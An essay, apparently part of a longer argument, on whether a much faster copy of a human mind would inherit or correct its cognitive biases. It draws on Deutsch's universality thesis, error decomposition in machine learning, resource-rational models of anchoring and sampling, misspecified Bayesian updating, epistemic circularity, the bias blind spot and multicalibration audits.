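The commenter was describing how well a mind works now, while Temple was describing what it can become. Both can be right about the copied researcher, because the copy starts with an uncorrected bias but nothing about its hardware forces it to keep that bias.

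Patel pointed out that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that a group so large can't have defective hardware, so the cause must be software. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. By contrast, he said, some of his own relatives had to emigrate and quickly picked up languages they had never wanted to speak.

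Patel brought up identical twins raised by different families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait might lead adults to treat both twins in the same way. As Patel objected, parents would then be responding reliably to a trait that researchers have failed to find, and Deutsch offered no evidence that it exists. Even if Deutsch is right, the literacy figures suggest that people may keep biases they could change, since on his account a fifth of adults could change their software enough to read a form and many of them never do.

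### What the comparison with computers leaves out

Deutsch remarked to Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Pinker said that it would still be a poor choice for playing video games. Two universal computers can compute the same functions yet differ enormously in speed, memory and reliability. Deutsch knows this, and told Patel that understanding universality requires separating limits of time and memory from limits of computational capacity. But the limits he sets aside are most of what matters for rationality, because people have to form beliefs with the time and evidence they have.

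How quickly a machine solves a problem depends on its method as well as its hardware. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 possible trips to choose from. A program that checks every trip takes almost two years on a computer that checks a billion a second. A cleverer program, which builds the best long routes from the best shorter ones, needs roughly 4 × 10^8 steps and finishes on the same computer in under a second. The first program would still take about 17 hours on a computer 1,000 times faster. Both programs always find the shortest trip eventually, but only the second would help someone who needed it within a few hours.

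On the most generous reading, the universality thesis implies that a general mind can get any question that has an answer right with a finite amount of thinking. How rational the mind is depends on how many questions it gets right in the time available, and on how confidently it holds wrong answers in the meantime. One mind might be right about nine questions in ten by a certain date and another about one in ten, even if both would eventually get them all right.

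The generous reading probably claims too much, because a mind that can reach an answer may never do so. A universal computer stuck in a loop is still universal. Deutsch himself told Sana's interviewers that there is "no upper limit to the size of error we can make." He also believes that our ancestors had the full human capacity for creating explanations for hundreds of thousands of years, and that hardly anything improved in that time because each generation trained its children to dread new ideas. This is speculative, since we can learn little from old tools about how parents treated their children. But anyone who accepts it has to accept that universal minds can stay wrong for a very long time. Speeding them up 1,000 times would only compress 300,000 years of stagnation into 300.

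### Finite memory and unknown blind spots

Turing's universal computer has unlimited memory, which no brain has. An idea too big for any brain to hold would be out of reach in practice, and to someone who failed to grasp it, lacking the memory would feel the same as lacking a concept. Deutsch replies that we can always add memory, and have been doing so since people invented writing. He likes a remark attributed to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

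Pencil and paper extend what a person can compute, but it is less clear how far they extend what she can understand. With enough paper, she could work through an AGI's program one operation at a time without knowing what any of the operations was for. If the AGI performed 10^15 operations a second and she performed one, she would need about 32 million years to work through one second of its thought. Memory connected directly to the brain would help more, because it could become part of the thinker, but nobody yet knows how to build it. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand the speed and memory of human brains.

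By Amdahl's law, a person who hands half of her thinking to an infinitely fast computer and does the rest herself only doubles her overall speed. Deutsch estimates that he writes about twice as fast with language models, which implies that they do at least half of the work. To keep up with a copy of herself that runs 1,000 times faster, a person would have to hand over at least 99.9% of her thinking. It would be hard to describe the result as a human being with a better tool, though Deutsch might not object, since he expects people and machines to merge eventually.

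The human brain may have some fixed structure that keeps certain ideas from ever occurring to us. If so, adding memory wouldn't help, and we couldn't name any of the ideas we were missing. Deutsch answers that a claim of impossibility needs an explanation of why the thing is impossible. Without one, he told Patel, the same reasoning would support any suspicion, for example that a robot reciting a script had replaced Patel a minute earlier.

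This is a fair reply to someone who asserts that there are ideas we can never have, but it doesn't show that there are none. A reasoner can also have a serious blind spot that it is able to overcome. Each human eye, for instance, has a patch with no light receptors. The French physicist Edme Mariotte discovered it in the 1660s with a test that requires only two marks on a wall and about a minute. Anyone in antiquity could have done the test, but people had never thought to look, and nothing they saw gave them a reason to.

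### Which mind corrects its errors first

Suppose that the researcher would need 500 years of thought to see what is wrong with her faith in small trials. She will die long before then, but the copy will see it in six months, provided that it doesn't have to wait for new experiments. In general, if an error takes τ years of thinking to correct, a mind that runs k times faster corrects it in τ/k years. The universality thesis is poor support for the inheritance argument, because it rules out a permanent inherited limit and so implies that the faster mind can correct every error sooner.

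Deutsch accepts most of this. He told Sana's interviewers that a pure mathematician who can think 10 times as fast will think 10 times as much. He denies only that the advantage belongs to machines, because humans can use faster hardware too. But then he is comparing machines with people whose thinking has sped up by the same amount, and two equally fast minds with the same methods will progress at about the same rate. If the machine's creators haven't yet obtained the upgrade, the machine could be centuries ahead of them even if they differ only in speed.

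A defender of the inheritance argument can resist this conclusion only by arguing from how minds search, rather than from what they can reach. Suppose that each year of thinking gives the researcher a 0.2% chance of noticing her mistake. Over another 40 years of work, her chance is about 8%. The copy does 1,000 years of thinking in its first calendar year, so its chance over that year is about 86%. Suppose instead that each year she builds more theory on small trials and becomes quicker to dismiss the large ones that disagree, so that the chance halves with each year of thinking. The total then stays below 0.4%, however long or fast the copy runs. In both cases she is able to notice the mistake, and the universality thesis is true. The cases differ in whether her way of reasoning makes an error harder to find over time.

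## Which errors shrink with more computation

Whether more thinking removes an error depends on what caused it. A learner may be unable to consider the right answer, may have seen too few cases, or may not have finished working out what those cases imply. Statisticians had long analysed the first two causes together, and *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added the third, unfinished computation.

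Suppose the medical researcher wants to predict how far a drug lowers blood pressure at a given dose. The effect levels off at high doses, but she considers only straight lines. She has data on 50 patients, and she adjusts her line by trial and error until she runs out of time. Let L be a rule's average squared error on new patients, and compare four rules:

- f*, the best rule anyone could use, which still makes errors because patients differ in ways that the dose doesn't reveal
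- g, the best straight line
- gₙ, the line that best fits her n = 50 patients
- h, the line she has when she stops

Her excess error is the difference between L(h) and L(f*), and it splits into three parts:

L(h) − L(f*) = [L(g) − L(f*)] + [L(gₙ) − L(g)] + [L(h) − L(gₙ)]

Approximation error, L(g) − L(f*), comes from considering only straight lines. Estimation error, L(gₙ) − L(g), comes from using 50 patients, who are an imperfect sample. Optimisation error, L(h) − L(gₙ), comes from stopping before she has found the best fit. If f*, g, gₙ and h have errors of 40, 46, 49 and 54, her excess error of 14 consists of 6 from approximation, 3 from estimation and 5 from optimisation. A copy of her that runs 1,000 times faster has time to find gₙ, which removes the optimisation error of 5. It would need more patients to remove the estimation error of 3, and it can't remove the approximation error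 of 6 while it considers only straight lines.

Speed can still reduce the other two errors indirectly if lack of time caused them. A learner without enough time for all its data has to choose between reading new examples and rereading old ones, as *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) describes. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that a learner that wants a more exact fit may have to use fewer examples or simpler hypotheses. A doctor with more journals than she can read has the same problem, and a fast copy of her could read them all and try curves in addition to straight lines. But if she has data on only 50 patients and a free week to study it, the copy will gain almost nothing.

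Considering more hypotheses can also make predictions worse. According to *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), a larger hypothesis class has a lower approximation error but can have a higher estimation error because of overfitting. With 50 patients and 1,000 years, the copy could find an elaborate curve that passes close to every data point but predicts new patients worse than the straight line did. Optimisation error can even be negative, since a learner that stops early sometimes predicts better than one that has had time to fit all the noise in its sample.

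### A bias that more samples remove

On average, people overestimate the probability of unlikely events and underestimate the probability of likely ones. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains this by supposing that people estimate a probability from a small number of cases they remember or imagine. Someone estimating their chance of knocking a coconut off its stand at a fair might picture a few throws and count the hits. If they picture one throw and it hits, the raw frequency is 100%, which is far too confident. In the model, people correct for this by adding b imaginary hits and b imaginary misses to the count. With b = 1, one hit in one throw gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds.

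Let p be the probability implied by everything the person knows, and N the number of mental samples. The judged probability then averages

(Np + b)/(N + 2b)

With p = 0.1 and b = 1, the average judgment is 0.233 for 4 samples and 0.108 for 100. The bias is b(1 − 2p)/(N + 2b), so doubling N roughly halves the bias when N is large. A mind 1,000 times faster than one that draws 4 samples could draw 4,000 in the same time, and its judgments would average 0.1002.

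The same arithmetic can produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction because each one takes more work to check. Suppose p is 0.10 for rain and 0.08 for rain with wind, and someone draws 10 samples for rain but only 4 for the combination. Their judgments will average 0.167 for rain and 0.220 for rain with wind, which is incoherent. With 1,000 times as many samples of each, the fallacy disappears because the averages fall to 0.100 and 0.080.

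Zhu and colleagues are reluctant to call the pull towards 0.5 a bias, because it makes judgments from small samples more accurate on average. It is still a systematic error, though it may be the best that a mind with four samples can do. Either way, the error shrinks as the mind draws more samples.

The psychologists Costello and Watts had proposed a different explanation, under which speed would not help. They suggested that people misread a fixed proportion d of their memories, counting some hits as misses and some misses as hits. The average judgment of an event with probability p is then (1 − 2d)p + d, however many memories a person consults. If d is 1/6 and p is 0.1, the average is 0.233 whether the person consults 4 memories or 4,000. Both formulas can fit people's average judgments of simple events equally well, so we can't tell from those averages whether more thinking would remove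 the bias.

The two models make different predictions about judgments of conditional probability, such as the chance that a random day is frosty given that it is icy. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments on such judgments, and their model predicted the average answers better. This is some evidence that more samples would help, although which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples they assumed people draw. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to confidence and response times, using mental samples that tend to resemble the ones before them. A hundred such samples contain less information than a hundred independent ones, so a careful reasoner would need more of them before moving away from 0.5.

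Extra samples bring a judgment closer to p, which is the reasoner's underlying belief and may be wrong. Suppose the researcher's memory implies that 10% of drugs that do well in small trials go on to fail in large ones, while the real figure is 50%. With 4 samples, she will say 23% on average, and with 100 she will say 11%. Thinking longer moves her further from the truth, because the error from using few samples happened to push her answer towards the real figure.

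Her memory might also be a poor source of samples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who founded the modern study of cognitive biases, observed that people wrongly think more words begin with k than have k as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Someone who recalled 10,000 words this way would only get a more precise estimate of how easily the words come to mind, not of how common they are.

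### Why people stop near the anchor

In another of their experiments, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then estimated the percentage, and their estimates were higher when the wheel had landed on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the number, the anchor, and adjusting too little.

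Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, explain the small adjustment as a sensible way to save time. In their model, the mind repeatedly makes a small random change to its current estimate. It keeps the new estimate if that is more plausible. If it is less plausible, the mind still keeps it with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the old estimate. After enough steps, each value comes up as often as the person's knowledge warrants, and the starting point no longer matters. But the early steps reduce the error most, and every step takes time, so it is best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

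A simplified version shows what speed would do. Suppose the anchor is D away from the answer the person's knowledge supports, each adjustment leaves a fraction r of the remaining error, each unit of error costs e, and each adjustment costs c in time. After t adjustments the total cost is eDrᵗ + ct. This is lowest when the remaining error is

c/(e ln(1/r))

The remaining bias is proportional to the time a single adjustment takes. A machine that runs 1,000 times faster makes each adjustment in a thousandth of the time, so it should stop with a thousandth of the bias. If each adjustment removes 10% of the remaining error, that requires only about 66 more adjustments.

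The result assumes that an hour is worth the same to the machine as to a person. If the machine has 1,000 times as many questions to answer, each adjustment takes the place of as much work on other questions as it would for a person, so the machine should remain just as anchored. A machine that is only faster loses this bias only if it takes more steps on each question than a person does.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the theory by varying the penalties for time and errors. Participants saw ten earlier departures and predicted when a commuter would get on a bus. In some rounds they lost points for each second they took, and in some rounds they lost points for errors. The researchers measured adjustment as the share of the distance from the starting point to the right answer that people covered. In the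 first experiment, participants chose their own starting points, and time penalties reduced the adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% among the 24 people in the analysis. In the second, the researchers gave 43 people starting points, and time penalties reduced the adjustment from 37.2% to 28.2%. Penalties for errors increased the adjustment in both experiments.

Even when people lost points for errors and faced no penalty for taking time, they covered only 58% of the distance in the first experiment and 44% in the second. Some of that shortfall isn't bias, because bus delays are partly random and even a perfect forecaster would predict less extreme delays than the most extreme ones that occurred. The difference between conditions is better evidence, and it is in the direction the theory predicts. But Lieder and colleagues tested only two levels of time penalty, so they could not show that the bias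 shrinks gradually as the penalty falls.

Experiments from 2010 by Simmons and colleagues, cited in a 2017 paper by Lieder and colleagues, suggested that rewards for accuracy make people adjust further from an anchor only if they know which direction to adjust. A person who doesn't know whether the anchor is too high or too low can think for a long time and still stay near it.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources. The more of our biases turn out to be ways of saving computation, the more of them a faster copy of a human mind could avoid.

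### A bias that more computation leaves in place

Suppose a reasoner is sure that a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, and considers the two equally likely. The coin is actually fair. Each head is twice as likely if the probability is 0.6, so it doubles the odds in favour of 0.6. Each tail multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. One head and one tail together multiply them by 8/7, and a fair coin produces heads and tails in about equal numbers. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6, and after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads they are about 10^29 to 1.

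The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth, as the average rate at which evidence builds up against it. If the true probability of heads is q and the hypothesis gives h, the divergence per toss is

q ln(q/h) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − h))

With q = 0.5, this is 0.087 for the hypothesis of 0.3 and 0.020 for the hypothesis of 0.6. Both hypotheses are wrong, but evidence builds up against 0.3 more than four times as fast as against 0.6, so belief settles on 0.6.

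The reasoner's predictions get worse as this happens. Before any tosses, it averages its two hypotheses and gives heads a probability of 0.45. After 10 tosses with 5 heads, it gives 0.498, which is almost exactly right. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it gives 0.5996, and it will stay there. It now expects heads 60% of the time but gets them 50% of the time, so it is badly calibrated, and further tosses only make it more confident. More computation would not help, because the reasoner already applies the rules of probability exactly.

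All the lasting error here is approximation error. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that, under certain technical conditions, if none of a reasoner's hypotheses is true, its belief concentrates on those with the smallest divergence from the truth. If several tie, belief need not settle on any one of them. Suppose the coin is fair, but the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. After 10,000 tosses, that difference is typically about 80, which gives odds of around 10^14 to 1 for one wrong hypothesis. If the tosses continue, the reasoner will eventually be equally sure of the other.

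In Bayesian terms, a hypothesis that the reasoner can't consider has a prior probability of zero. Updating multiplies the prior by a number that depends on the evidence, so the probability stays at zero. But evidence can overcome a very small prior. If the reasoner had given the hypothesis of a fair coin one chance in a million, that hypothesis would become as probable as 0.6 after about 640 tosses on average, and more probable after that.

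The researcher could be in the same position. Suppose she considers only two explanations for a run of successful small trials, that the drug works or that all the results were luck. She never considers that journals publish the successful trials and not the failures. As her copy reads more of the archive, it finds more successes, luck becomes a less likely explanation, and the copy becomes more certain that the drug works. It can escape this error only if it first suspects that its list of explanations is incomplete and then adds another.

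### What more time does for people

The nearest human equivalent to a speed-only machine is a person with more time. In 2020, Lawson, Larrick and Soll published an online experiment that compared the benefit of thinking more slowly with that of knowing the right rule. Participants first answered 12 easy questions, two for each of six statistical rules, that tested whether they knew the rules. In one, they ranked how likely it was that a woman's car had Bluetooth speakers, was green, or both. At least a day later, they answered 12 harder problems that required the same rules but had tempting wrong answers. One was the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

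The researchers randomly assigned participants to give their first answer, to reflect deeply, or, in the control group, to give their best answer in whatever time they wanted. The first-answer group got 52.2% of the harder problems right, the reflective group 61.6% and the control group 58.9%. Rushing people lowered their score by 6.7 percentage points compared with the control group. Telling them to reflect raised it by only 2.7 points, and that gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for which rules people knew.

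Knowledge of the rules made a much larger difference. In the control group, people who had missed both easy questions about a rule got 26.5% of the matching harder problems right, compared with 68.5% for those who had answered both correctly, a gap of 42 points. Much of that gap probably reflects general ability or education, because answers to the easy questions about a different rule also predicted a gap, averaging 30.7 points. Answers about the relevant rule were still clearly better predictors than answers about any other rule. But the researchers didn't teach anyone the rules, so the figures don't measure how much a person would gain by learning one.

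Lawson, Larrick and Soll found no sign that extra time helps mainly the people who know the rule and need a moment to apply it. Telling people to reflect helped those who knew the rule about as much, or as little, as those who didn't. A likely reason is that the control group could already take as long as they liked, and those who needed another moment took it.

Naturally reflective people did much better. On a three-question test of whether people override a tempting wrong answer, those who scored 0 later solved 42.0% of the harder problems, while those who scored 3 solved 70.4%. The evidence Sotala cites about intelligence and overconfidence also comes from comparing different people. The experiment suggests caution about such evidence, because instructing people to reflect improved their results only very slightly, despite the large gap between more and less reflective people.

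Another group gave a first answer and then reconsidered it. Their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, so most of their correct final answers had been right the first time. Reconsidering reduced their errors by about a sixth, and their final accuracy was no better than the control group's. Results like this are one reason many psychologists no longer believe that intuition causes errors and deliberation corrects them.

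Deliberation helps more on problems where people already know enough to check their answer. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. In a pilot by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 9% of 88 people got this right at first and 32% after reflection. That is a large improvement, but about two thirds still got it wrong, even though checking the answer requires only addition.

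In Nairobi, Enke and colleagues offered people the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. People spent substantially longer on the questions, but their accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, the reflection test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%.

Instruction seems to reduce errors more than incentives do. Several teams have found that after one short explanation of a bias and the correct method, people can often solve other problems with the same structure. The explanation gives them a rule from outside, which is new data rather than more computation. Psychologists still dispute whether it improves deliberation or first intuitions.

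*A diffusion model analysis of belief bias* (Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) examines people's tendency to accept an argument because they find its conclusion believable. It describes recent evidence against the common assumption that sound reasoning is slow and biased reasoning is fast. It also describes an alternative in which people process an argument's logic and the believability of its conclusion at the same time. A diffusion model represents a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that drifts towards one answer or the other until it reaches a threshold. More careful people have a higher threshold, so they take longer.

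A simple diffusion model has thresholds at an equal distance a on either side of the starting point, an average drift of v towards the correct answer, and random noise of standard size. The chance of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−2va)). If v is 0.5, a person who takes more care, raising a from 1 to 3, increases this chance from 73% to 95%. If v is −0.5, because the believable answer has more pull than the logical one, the same extra care reduces it from 27% to 5%. Like the reasoner with the coin, the person becomes more likely to reach whichever answer their processing favours.

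These experiments test the effect of minutes of extra thought, but the copied researcher has centuries. In a few more minutes, people can mostly just apply rules they already know, while with much longer they may discover new ones. People gambled with dice for thousands of years before mathematicians began working out a general theory of probability in the 1650s, and today a student can learn the conjunction rule in an afternoon. An average participant's failure to find the rule during a survey is therefore weak evidence about what the copy would find in 1,000 years, especially if something in that time gave it reason to think a rule was missing.

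## How a reasoner can find its own errors, and when it cannot

Before the copied researcher can look for a missing rule, she has to suspect that something is wrong with the rules she has, and she can judge those rules only by using them. This is less of a problem when an error makes a reasoner contradict itself, because more computation will expose it. But if an error fits with everything else the reasoner believes, the reasoner can check its work for centuries and find nothing wrong.

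### Methods that rate themselves best

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis considered someone looking for a method of reasoning to trust. They want the most accurate one, but they can't observe accuracy in advance, and they need a method to estimate it. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines that rank one another, whose rankings don't help until you have decided which magazine to believe. He called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, none of its rivals is more accurate.

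A method of reasoning is immodest if using it leads you to estimate that no other method is more accurate. Even a bad method can be immodest. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes." But he argued that a method without immodesty is worse, because it leads you to estimate that another method is more accurate, and trusting it then means switching to that one. This is one way a fast machine could improve without outside help, and it could switch methods much sooner than its creators could. It would stop at the first immodest method it reached, whether or not that method was good.

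Lewis worked out where this leads for a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose n patients took a drug and h of them recovered. Carnap's methods add imaginary cases to the count, as the Bayesian Sampler does. With λ imaginary patients, half of whom recover, the next patient's chance of recovery is

(h + λ/2)/(n + λ)

A larger λ makes the reasoner slower to learn from experience. Lewis measured accuracy by mean squared error and proved that, for any given sample, exactly one value of λ is immodest. If every patient so far has recovered, that value is 0, and a reasoner with λ = 0 is certain that the next patient will recover too, even after seeing only one recovery. Lewis thought such certainty plainly unreasonable. He preferred to keep the requirement of immodesty and look for a different measure of accuracy.

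A critic objected the next year that Lewis's estimates of accuracy had included possibilities that the evidence already ruled out. Without those, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence, so the requirement can't help anyone choose between them. A single forecast shows how this can happen. Suppose the researcher believes that a drug has a probability p of working. If someone announces a probability of x, she expects their squared error to be

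p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

A forecaster who uses her own probabilities to calculate expected squared error will expect her own forecast to do best, whatever it is. Say she gives a drug a 90% chance of working after a promising small trial. She expects a squared error of 0.09 for herself and 0.25 for a colleague who says 50%. If only half of such drugs work, her average error will be 0.41 and her colleague's 0.25. Thinking 1,000 times faster would only get her to the wrong figure of 0.09 sooner. To find out that her average error is 0.41, she needs to see how the drugs turned out.

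### A faculty that vouches for itself

Checking results requires faculties too. William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, discussed the attempt to show that sense perception is reliable by citing its track record. If one person believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another can check by looking, but that also relies on sense perception. Photographs don't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to look at them. Pointing to the successful predictions our senses let us make doesn't help either, because we use our senses to find out whether a prediction succeeded. Alston called a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source. He thought that memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning were plausibly basic as well.

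Alston called the track-record argument epistemically circular because anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on its conclusion in practice, even though the conclusion is not one of the premises. He still thought that if a perceptual belief can be justified just by arising from experience in the normal way, with no strong reason against it, then the premises can be justified, and so can the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade anyone who distrusts their senses. Nor can anyone show that all their beliefs are justified at once, because the demonstration will eventually appeal to something it was supposed to establish.

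Alston asked whether a reliable faculty can support trust in itself. The dispute about speed depends more on whether an unreliable faculty would fail its own test, and for random errors it often would. Suppose the researcher has to judge whether each trial is sound, and carelessly misjudges 10% of them. If she goes through the pile twice, her two verdicts will differ on 18% of the trials, so she can see that she makes mistakes. Taking the majority of three readings reduces her errors to 2.8%, and a copy with time for 100 readings could remove nearly all of them.

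Now suppose she gets 10% wrong because she always accepts small trials. Her verdicts will agree on every reading, so she will conclude that she is very reliable, and more readings will make her more confident.

The researcher could still notice a bias of this kind if two of her methods gave different answers. A straight stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, and people with only sight or only touch would have had more trouble discovering refraction. The researcher trusts both large and small trials. Whenever a large trial contradicts a small one, she has a reason to doubt one of them, though she may keep blaming the large one.

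### The reasoner who expects reversals

Even a reasoner who sees every outcome may fail to learn from them. David Hume argued in the 18th century that past success is a reason to trust induction only if we already assume that the future will be like the past. Skillful Reasoning's online guide *Hume's Problem of Induction* illustrates this with a counterinductivist, who expects patterns to reverse and so concludes, after a long run of wrong predictions, that they will start coming true.

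With λ = 2, Carnap's formula gives an event that has happened h times out of n a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). A counterinductivist might swap successes and failures and use (n − h + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 sunrises in 100 days, Carnap's formula gives tomorrow's sunrise a probability of 101/102, and the reversed formula gives it 1/102. By then the counterinductivist's prediction that the sun will not rise has failed 100 times. Applying the reversed formula to that record gives the prediction a 101/102 chance of succeeding tomorrow, and after 1,000 failures the chance rises to 1,001/1,002. Outcomes correct a reasoner only if it revises its probabilities in the right direction in response. The counterinductivist revises them in the wrong direction, so more data and greater speed both make its error worse.

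Expecting a reversal is sometimes sensible, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gives an example in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), in which someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If every proportion of red balls was equally likely at the start, and drawing doesn't change it, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with 10 red and 10 white balls, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining 11 are red. The rules of probability don't determine which assumption to start from.

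Yudkowsky thinks there is no neutral ground from which to refute the counterinductivist, just as no argument would convince a rock. He advises using your current best reasoning to examine every principle you rely on, including induction and trust in your own brain, then changing any that do badly and examining everything again with the improved set. He accepts that this is circular, but denies that it justifies every circular argument. A sheet of paper might state that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams, but nothing about how the words got there would explain why they should match real helium. For brains there is such an explanation, because natural selection would soon have eliminated any that systematically expected the reverse of what experience suggested.

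In *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws*, Yudkowsky compares the brain to a flawed lens. A mouse's brain is also flawed, but a person can understand some of their own brain's flaws and correct for them. He once asked someone in a chatroom why they expected no nuclear war for 100 years, and they answered, "Pure hope." Anyone who sees that hope is not evidence about wars can discount a belief that rests on it. One reader commented that the lens may see only parts of itself, and only some of its flaws.

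Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that a flawed reasoner can't improve at all. He points out that people who leave a religion often do so because of doubts they had while they still believed, for instance when their prayers went unanswered. They used some of their standards to reject others. He is also right that nobody has a better option than using the mind they have.

The argument from natural selection supports a much weaker conclusion. Evolution removed errors that killed our ancestors or their children, and trusting a trial of 20 patients over a trial of 2,000 was not one of them. The argument gives us good reason to think that human brains, and copies that are only faster, mostly learn in the right direction. But it doesn't guarantee that someone with a smaller bias will ever recognize it as an error.

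### Whether abler people see their own biases better

If better minds saw their own flaws more clearly, more able people should have a more accurate view of their biases. In 2002, the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues reported that people rate themselves as less prone to common biases than others, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether this blind spot shrinks with ability. They described seven biases to participants, who rated how prone they and the average person were to each. The researchers then compared the gap between the two ratings with four measures of what they called cognitive sophistication: self-reported scores on the SAT (a US college entrance exam), the short reflection test that includes the bat-and-ball problem, and two questionnaires, one about enjoying thought and one about being open-minded.

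Of the 28 correlations, 24 were positive and 17 were statistically significant. If anything, more sophisticated people had slightly larger blind spots. West and colleagues also measured some of the biases directly, and people who thought themselves unusually free of a bias generally showed as much of it as anyone else. This counts against the explanation that the more sophisticated people really were less biased than average and knew it.

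The New Yorker reported the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid." A LessWrong post, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that West and colleagues had never said smart people are more biased. They had stated twice that most biases weaken with ability, and that the blind spot was an exception. Myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when producing or weighing arguments, may be another exception. Stanovich et al. (2013) reviewed experiments on it and found that it had very little relation to intelligence.

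Later studies also found the blind spot, but they did not consistently find its link with ability. In 2015, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues tested 14 mostly social biases, such as favouring one's own group. They found no correlation between the blind spot and self-reported verbal SAT scores, and a small negative correlation with mathematics scores. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, ran two experiments with 1,057 people in total. In the first, 653 people rated the average respondent's bias at 4.73 on a seven-point scale and their own at 4.20. The gap appeared for all 14 biases.

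Mandel and colleagues doubt that this gap mainly reflects poor self-knowledge. In a typical study, participants first read that people in general show a certain bias. When they then rate the average person as biased, they may just be repeating what they read, and nothing similar prompts them to call themselves biased. If so, people should agree more about others than about themselves, and in the first experiment they did. The experiments supported this explanation more than the other two they tested.

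The studies together give no good evidence that ability helps people see their own biases, and only weak evidence that it makes them worse at it. They compare different people, so they can't show what one person would notice with more time. In a more relevant 2007 study by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, participants reported that they judged their own bias largely by looking inward for biased thoughts, and other people's by how people tend to behave. Someone who overrates small trials finds no such thought when she looks, because the trials seem convincing to her. Mandel and colleagues knew of no earlier replication of this finding. If it is right, the copy would learn less about its biases from a thousand years of introspection than from an afternoon with a list of its past predictions.

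### Auditing forecasts against outcomes

A forecaster's predictions can be well calibrated overall and still be biased. Suppose a forecaster gives every event a 70% chance, and 70% of the events happen. If half of the events are of a kind that happens 80% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that happens 60% of the time, the forecasts are too low for the first kind and too high for the second. An audit can find these errors only if it can tell the two kinds apart.

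In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues published a general procedure for such audits in a paper called *Multicalibration*. They were concerned with fairness, since a program that predicts who will repay a loan can be well calibrated over the whole population while misjudging the members of a minority. Their procedure uses a set of forecasts, the outcomes and a list of groups:

1. Pick a group from the list, and within it the events that received roughly the same forecast.
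2. Compare the average forecast for those events with the proportion that happened.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, shift those forecasts by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group on the list has a gap larger than the tolerance.

Groups can overlap, so a shift that corrects one may undo the correction to another. This can't go on for ever, because every shift reduces the mean squared error over all events. Within a group, the mean squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance of the misses. Shifting every forecast in the group by the average miss removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. If the group contains a fraction w of all events and its forecasts are off by δ on average, the error over all events falls by wδ².

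The error can't go below zero, so the number of shifts is limited. In the example, the error starts at 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If the procedure ignores gaps smaller than 0.1 and sets of forecasts that cover less than 5% of events, each shift lowers the error by at least 0.05 × 0.1², or 0.0005, so there can be at most 420 shifts. With both halves on the list, two shifts are enough. The audit raises the forecasts for one half to 80% and lowers those for the other to 60%. Each shift reduces the error by 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005, and together they bring it from 0.21 to 0.20.

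Rereading the forecasts would never have produced that gain, small as it may look, because finding the fault required both the outcomes and some way of telling the halves apart. For the medical researcher, the useful group would be drugs whose evidence comes from trials with fewer than 50 patients. If the archive records the size of each trial, an audit that checks this group will expose her bias. If the archive contains neither the sizes nor anything else that distinguishes small trials from large ones, no amount of computation will expose it.

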